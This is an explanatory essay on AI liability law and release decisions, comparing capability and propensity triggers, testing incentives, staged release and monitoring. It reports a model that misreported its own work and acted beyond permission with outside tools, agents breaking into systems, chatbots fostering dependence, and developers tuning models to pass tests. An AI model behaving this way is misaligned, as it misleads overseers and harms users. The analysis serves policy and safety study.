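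New York has had a similar law since November 2025. It requires operators of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts, and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human.

These laws do much less to address dependence. An early version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging people to use them more, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. The final law requires operators to remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break. An adult who becomes dependent on a chatbot without any mention of self-harm must still persuade a court that the injury was of a foreseeable kind.

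### Whether testing creates liability

If liability depends on what a developer could foresee, testing might seem to increase its legal risk. Suppose two companies release equally harmful chatbots, but only one has measured how often its model encourages dependence. That company's report becomes the plaintiff's best evidence, while the other company can say it didn't know about the problem.

A company's internal research can be used against it in court, which may discourage companies from doing such research. In *Garcia*, the judge relied on allegations about Google's internal research when she found it plausible that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, partly because Ford's own crash tests had shown the Pinto's fuel system was unsafe. Court filings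 by American school districts allege that Meta ended an internal study in 2020 after people who gave up Facebook for a week reported feeling less lonely and depressed. Meta says the study's method was flawed.

How strong the incentive is depends on the cost of fixing what a test finds. Suppose a model has a fault that will injure ten people, each with a claim worth $1 million. If the developer does not test, the plaintiffs have a 50% chance of winning. If it tests and releases the model unchanged, their chance rises to 90% and punitive damages triple each award. Testing costs $0.5 million, and a fix prevents eight of the ten injuries, with a 50% chance of liability for the other two. With these invented numbers, the developer's expected costs are:

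| Choice | If the fix costs $1 million | If the fix costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Don't test | $5 million | $5 million |
| Test and fix | $2.5 million | $11.5 million |
| Test and release unchanged | $27.5 million | $27.5 million |

A selfish developer should test for faults that are cheap to fix, but does best not to look for those that are expensive to fix. Emotional reliance may well be expensive to fix, because the warmth that makes some people dependent on a chatbot also makes it popular. The argument that testing creates liability is therefore most convincing for behaviour that encourages emotional reliance, which capability thresholds also miss.

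One reply is that a company is responsible for what it should have known. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, an American appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and said they had a duty to test their products. If courts treated a deliberate failure to test as harshly as known danger, the cost of not testing in the example would rise to $27 million, and testing and fixing would be the cheapest choice in both columns.

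This reply works well when the question is what kind of harm could occur, since anyone can learn that from published research. It works less well when the question is a particular model's tendency, because an outsider may be unable to show what testing would have found. Punitive damages also generally require proof that the company consciously disregarded a danger, and an internal report makes that easier to prove.

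Strict liability would remove more of a company's incentive to avoid learning about defects, since it would pay for them whether or not it knew, but the threat of punitive damages would remain. The law professor John McGinnis, quoted in JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), objects that courts can't know enough to weigh all the consequences of such a rule, and that it could discourage AI systems that do far more good than harm. His objection has some force for chatbots, because the people they have helped don't appear in court.

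Legislators can also require all companies to test, so that none gains by staying ignorant. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice have already agreed to test for the risks they identify. But a law that depends on actual knowledge can give companies a reason not to investigate. SB 243's extra protections for minors apply when the operator knows that a user is a minor, so an operator that never checks ages may avoid some of these obligations.

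A legislature could also create a safe harbour, which protects companies that meet stated conditions. Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots gives suppliers a defence against certain claims if they follow a written policy that includes testing before release and regularly afterwards. Under such a rule, however, companies can choose easy tests. GPT-Live-1 did better on emotional-reliance prompts written from OpenAI's policies than on prompts from real users, and a supplier looking for legal protection would prefer to report the higher score. A legislature could reduce this problem by specifying the tests and protecting a developer only if it acted on any bad results before release.

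## Choosing which evidence should stop a release

The prospect of a lawsuit gives a developer a reason to hold back a harmful model, but the developer still has to decide which test results are bad enough to stop a release. In 2026, Anthropic held back a leading model because of what it could do, while OpenAI held one back because of what it tended to do.

### Two models held back in 2026

In April, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, these organisations were to use the model to secure their software. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors did, so the threshold for restricting the model was largely a matter of its own judgement.

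The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. A demonstration can prove that a model has an ability without settling how much that ability matters.

Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. According to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), the model's safeguards send some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had waited only until it could limit the public's access to the dangerous ability, which the model still had.

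CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October. OpenAI cancelled the launch on 28 September. Zeff (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it did poorly on alignment tests. It was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

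OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". As far as outsiders can tell, the bar was not a published number, and her statement doesn't specify how far the model fell short. News reports differ on what OpenAI decided. The Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) calls it a delay, while *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) says the company confirmed that it would not release the model. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. That month, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

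Earlier in September, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra with stronger safeguards, even though it had reached the Critical level for hacking. One reason to treat the two models differently may be that a developer can often block requests for a dangerous ability, for example by filtering them or checking who is asking. Filtering is harder when a model misreports its own work, because it can do so in any task.

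The GPT-6.1 decision also involved capability. According to Beaumont, Jain said that the model had become more persistent and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence made the model more useful, but it also made its tendency to exceed instructions more dangerous, because a weaker model with the same tendency would give up sooner.

Neither company was dealing with an ordinary chatbot that makes people dependent. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in 2025 even though the model did slightly worse than its predecessors on the company's test for emotional reliance.

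### Multiplying out the harm

One way to compare such different dangers is to estimate the harm a developer should expect from each:

expected harm = people exposed × rate of the behaviour × chance of harm each time × severity

Here the rate is the number of times the behaviour occurs per person per year. The table applies the formula to two imaginary models. One is a very capable agent that very rarely tries to break into a system outside its task. The other is a chatbot of ordinary ability that often encourages emotional reliance. All the numbers are invented.

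| | Capable agent | Ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 10 million | 500 million |
| Rate per 100,000 people a year | 0.1 | 2,000 |
| Occurrences a year | 10 | 10 million |
| Chance of harm each time | 1% | 5% |
| Severity of each harm | $5 billion | $1,000 |
| Expected harm a year | $500 million | $500 million |

A capability threshold for hacking would block the agent's release but not the chatbot's. A propensity limit of 50 per 100,000 would do the opposite, because the chatbot's rate is 40 times the limit and the agent's is one five-hundredth of it. A company that used only one of these triggers would miss half of the expected harm.

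It could instead give each behaviour its own limit, based on how much harm it is willing to accept:

limit = acceptable harm / (people exposed × chance of harm × severity)

If the company accepts $50 million a year in harm from each model, the limit is 200 failures per 100,000 for the chatbot and 0.01 per 100,000 for the agent. The company could check the chatbot's limit with a test of moderate size. For the agent, the rule of three requires about 30 million realistic trials without a failure, which is far too many to run when the tasks are long and use tools. But the company can test whether the agent can break into well-defended systems, and that is the best practical argument for a capability trigger here.

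The harms are equal in total but also differ in timing. The chatbot harms 500,000 people every year. The agent causes one disaster every ten years on average, so in most years its developer would see no harm.

The chance of harm is the least certain number in the chatbot's column. Researchers can count replies that encourage dependence, but they have little evidence of how often one of those replies leaves someone worse off. If the chance were 0.5% instead of 5%, the expected harm would fall to $50 million and the chatbot would be just within the limit. The $1,000 value assigned to a few months of worse relationships is also little more than a guess. The formula is still useful because people must state these assumptions to use it, and can then see which ones decide the result.

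By restricting access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic reduced the number of users and chose people less likely to misuse it. Retraining a model, as OpenAI would have had to do with GPT-6.1 Astra, lowers the rate of bad behaviour. Filters and monitors reduce the chance that such behaviour leads to harm.

A full comparison would also account for the benefits of release. A complete ban on a hacking model would keep it from people who want to use it to repair their software, so Anthropic's partial release made more sense.

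### Allowing for a wrong forecast

Before release, the developer has only a forecast of the rate. Suppose the limit is 50 cases per 100,000 people and the forecast is 20. OpenAI's replay forecasts, which count replies instead of people, were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. A fivefold error here could put the true rate at 100, twice the limit. The developer should therefore release the model in stages or delay it for more testing, even though the forecast is well within the limit.

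The simplest safety margin is to multiply every forecast by five and compare the result with the limit. Under this rule, only models with a forecast of 10 or less go straight to release. The rule treats the worst likely case as certain, so it will hold back many models that are fine.

A developer could instead estimate the chance that the true rate exceeds the limit. Suppose that 95% of forecasts are within a factor of five, that forecasts are as likely to be too low as too high, and that the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Then

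chance of exceeding the limit = 1 − Φ(ln(limit/forecast) / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, and σ = ln 5 / 1.96, or about 0.82.

| Forecast per 100,000 | True rate if five times higher | Chance that the true rate exceeds 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 50 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 100 | 13% |
| 40 | 200 | 39% |

Whether 13% is acceptable depends on how much worse it is to release a bad model than to delay a good one. If it is k times as bad, the developer should release only when the chance of exceeding the limit is below 1/(1 + k). With k = 4, the cut-off is 20%, so the developer can release the model with a forecast of 20. With k = 99, the cut-off is 1%, so the same forecasting error requires a larger margin, and the forecast must be no higher than about 7.

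The bell curve probably understates how often large errors occur. On these assumptions, an error as large as the 21-fold one for calculator hacking should occur less than once in 4,000 forecasts, but OpenAI made it in a set of 20. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far one can rely on the current method. For severe harms, a developer should use a bigger margin than the formula gives, or not rely on a forecast at all.

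A replay will also usually miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the riskier conversations and then correcting for the imbalance. For example, if 1% of conversations carry nearly all the risk, a developer could make them half of the sample and count each failure there as one-fiftieth of a failure. This would find more of the known dangers, but it would not catch a failure that appears only when the model gets a tool that nobody used in the old conversations.

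### Arguments for a capability trigger

A capability trigger doesn't require a forecast of how often a model will cause harm, so a developer can use it for harms that would be unacceptable even once. Company policies rely on it heavily. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports that many companies say they will halt development if a worrying capability emerges before the right protections are in place, and will test models in a way that doesn't underestimate what they can do.

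A capability result is also hard to dispute, and an outside tester with access to the model can repeat the demonstration.

These advantages don't help with the chatbot in the example, because a threshold low enough to stop it would also stop nearly every other chatbot, and so wouldn't help identify which models need fixing.

Something similar is happening with dangerous capabilities as models improve. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*, reported that OpenAI was already assuming new models could pose a high risk. This precaution is sensible, but once a company assumes every new model is over the threshold, the threshold no longer helps it decide which ones to hold back.

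The decision then depends on whether the safeguards are good enough. To judge that, staff need to know how often users will try to get around the safeguards, and whether the model itself will cooperate with them. A company that starts with a capability trigger will therefore need evidence about behaviour too.

### Arguments for a propensity trigger

A propensity trigger catches ordinary chatbots and would also catch a highly capable model that is less trustworthy than its predecessor. GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example so far. Its predecessor had already crossed the top hacking threshold, so another capability test would not have distinguished the model OpenAI was willing to release from the one it withheld.

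People can more easily dispute what a propensity test measures than what a capability test measures. When OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra the "most aligned" model available, a commentator asked in *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* how the company defined "aligned" and why it thought Astra was better than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Two companies could each choose test situations in which their own model does best. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. It acknowledges that each has shortcomings.

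Comparing a model with its predecessor on the same tests avoids part of this dispute. If the tests exaggerate deception, they probably do so for both models, and OpenAI can still tell which one is more deceptive. But a company that relied only on such comparisons, without a fixed limit on deception, could let standards slip. If it allows each new model to be 10% worse than the last, because differences that small look like noise, the rate of deception will have doubled after about eight releases.

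The objection that developers can train a model to pass is more serious. It applies even to a company that never trains on the test questions. Suppose the company tries five versions of a model, all over the limit, each with a 20% chance of passing because the test is noisy. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If the company releases a version that passed, that version's good score is mostly luck. A developer can reduce this problem by retesting the chosen version on situations kept out of the earlier tests.

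Training on failures can also make models safer in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company turned failures from actual use into new tests, and that models which did better on those tests then behaved more safely in use. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic had found instead that training on cases like the test improved little except the test score. The results may differ because OpenAI took its tests from the setting where it would use the model, though neither company set out to compare the two situations.

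A propensity trigger will also hold back some safe models. Suppose one in ten candidates is unsafe, and a test catches 80% of the unsafe ones but wrongly fails 15% of the others. Out of 100 candidates, it will stop 8 unsafe models and 13 or 14 safe ones, so most of the models it stops will be safe. Failing the test is therefore a poor reason to cancel a model, but a reasonable one to spend a few more weeks testing it, if a second, more careful test can separate the two groups.

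### Releasing in stages

A developer that can't tell from its tests whether a model is over the limit can release it to a small group and count how often the behaviour occurs. In the earlier example, the forecast was 20 and the true rate was possibly 100. With a million people using the chatbot for a month, and the behaviour spread evenly over the year, the developer should see about 17 cases if the forecast is right and about 83 if the true rate is 100. Chance variation would rarely hide a difference that large.

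At the higher rate, with a 5% chance of harm each time, the model would harm about four people in that month. If the company had released it straight to 500 million users, it would have harmed about 2,000 in the same period. The first group still bears a risk for everyone else's benefit, which is a good reason to ask for volunteers and to leave out the people most likely to be hurt. But leaving them out makes the count less useful, because the developer learns nothing about how the model behaves with lonely users or teenagers.

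The calculation also assumes that harm shows up within the month. A test group may like a warm chatbot for several weeks before anyone becomes dependent on it. Each stage therefore has to last about as long as the harm takes to develop, which will be difficult for companies that release a new model every month or two.

A small release would reveal almost nothing about the capable agent, because at its rate a million users would see 0.08 break-in attempts in a month. Staging can still reduce this type of risk if the developer chooses the first users for their trustworthiness, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with access approved customer by customer. Such a release controls who has the ability.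 To also learn how the model behaves, a developer may need a separate, random sample of users.

### Monitoring and rollback

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI gave some of its own staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. They saw unwanted behaviour that the existing tests had missed, and the company paused access. It built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier failures, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the following weeks.

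This worked because few people had access and OpenAI was watching them closely. Public releases are harder to watch. OpenAI needed about five days to notice and fully remove the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

A rollback helps more the sooner the developer notices the fault. The ordinary chatbot in the example causes about $1.4 million of harm a day. If the developer notices and removes the fault within five days, the total is about $7 million instead of $500 million for the year. If the harm is dependence that develops slowly and the developer takes six months to recognise it, half of the year's harm has already happened.

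For the capable agent, the first visible sign of a problem may be the $5 billion disaster. Restoring the earlier model would prevent a second disaster but not undo the first. A monitor has to stop the action while it is happening, so the developer should test how many attempts the monitor catches before relying on it. The developer also cannot roll back a model after publishing its weights, because other people can keep running their own copies.

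### Publishing the forecast

If a developer publishes its forecast and limit before release, outsiders can later check whether it kept to them. A statement that one model "didn't quite meet the bar", or that the next one did, is much harder to check. Williams and colleagues recommend putting both the predictions and the later results in system cards.

A record of past forecasts would also give regulators a fair way to set the safety margin. If the limit is 50 and a company's past forecasts have been off by a factor of five, it needs a forecast of 10 or less to release. If its forecasts become reliably accurate to within a factor of two, it can release with a forecast of 25. Better forecasting would then let the company release sooner, which might encourage it to check its old predictions, something OpenAI has so far done only in part.

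Publishing forecasts exposes the company to legal risk, since a plaintiff could use them to show that it expected the harm. A company might respond by forecasting only the behaviours it expects to do well on, so the rule would have to specify which behaviours to forecast and how to count them. It would also have to cover models the company decides not to release. If OpenAI had published the rates that led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders could compare them with those for GPT-6.2 and see whether OpenAI had fixed the problem or changed its standard.

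### Who has to prove what

When the evidence is inconclusive, the release decision depends on who has the burden of proof. A developer that has the burden must hold the model back until it can show that the risk is acceptable, but if the burden is on those who object, the developer may release the model unless someone finds a specific fault. Because tests of propensity are so often inconclusive, the choice of who has the burden will by itself decide many cases.

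OpenAI accepted a stricter burden of proof for training when it kept its largest planned run on hold in August 2026 to gather evidence of alignment. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on the day it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Full safety cases are still an aspiration, and the company admits that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

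The calculation with k supports a stricter burden of proof where the harm is irreversible. If a mistaken release would do 99 times as much harm as a delay, a developer needs to be 99% sure that the model is within the limit. If it would do only four times as much, 80% is enough. A company could reasonably release a chatbot that may be somewhat too flattering, watch it closely and correct it, but should not take the same approach to a possible attack on a power grid.

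The choice between the lighter and the stricter burden should depend on whether the injury is reversible, even when the company can replace the model in a day. Someone who has spent a month talking to a flattering chatbot may recover fully, but the families suing OpenAI allege that its chatbot contributed to deaths, which no rollback can undo. A developer could therefore apply the lighter burden to flattery and the stricter one to encouragement of suicide, even in the same model. Emotional reliance is harder to place because it is usually reversible but can isolate a person who is already at risk. The developer could use the lighter burden for most adults and the stricter one for users who show signs of danger, but it would then have to recognise those users.

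People also disagree about who should judge whether the burden has been met. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for holding the model back but argues that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public.

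His argument is stronger for propensity than for capability. An outside body that doubts a capability result can ask for access to the model and try to reproduce the result. To review the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, it would also need the test situations, the previous model's results, and enough records of real use to judge whether the tests resembled it. OpenAI holds most of that evidence, and its leaders lose revenue when a launch is cancelled.
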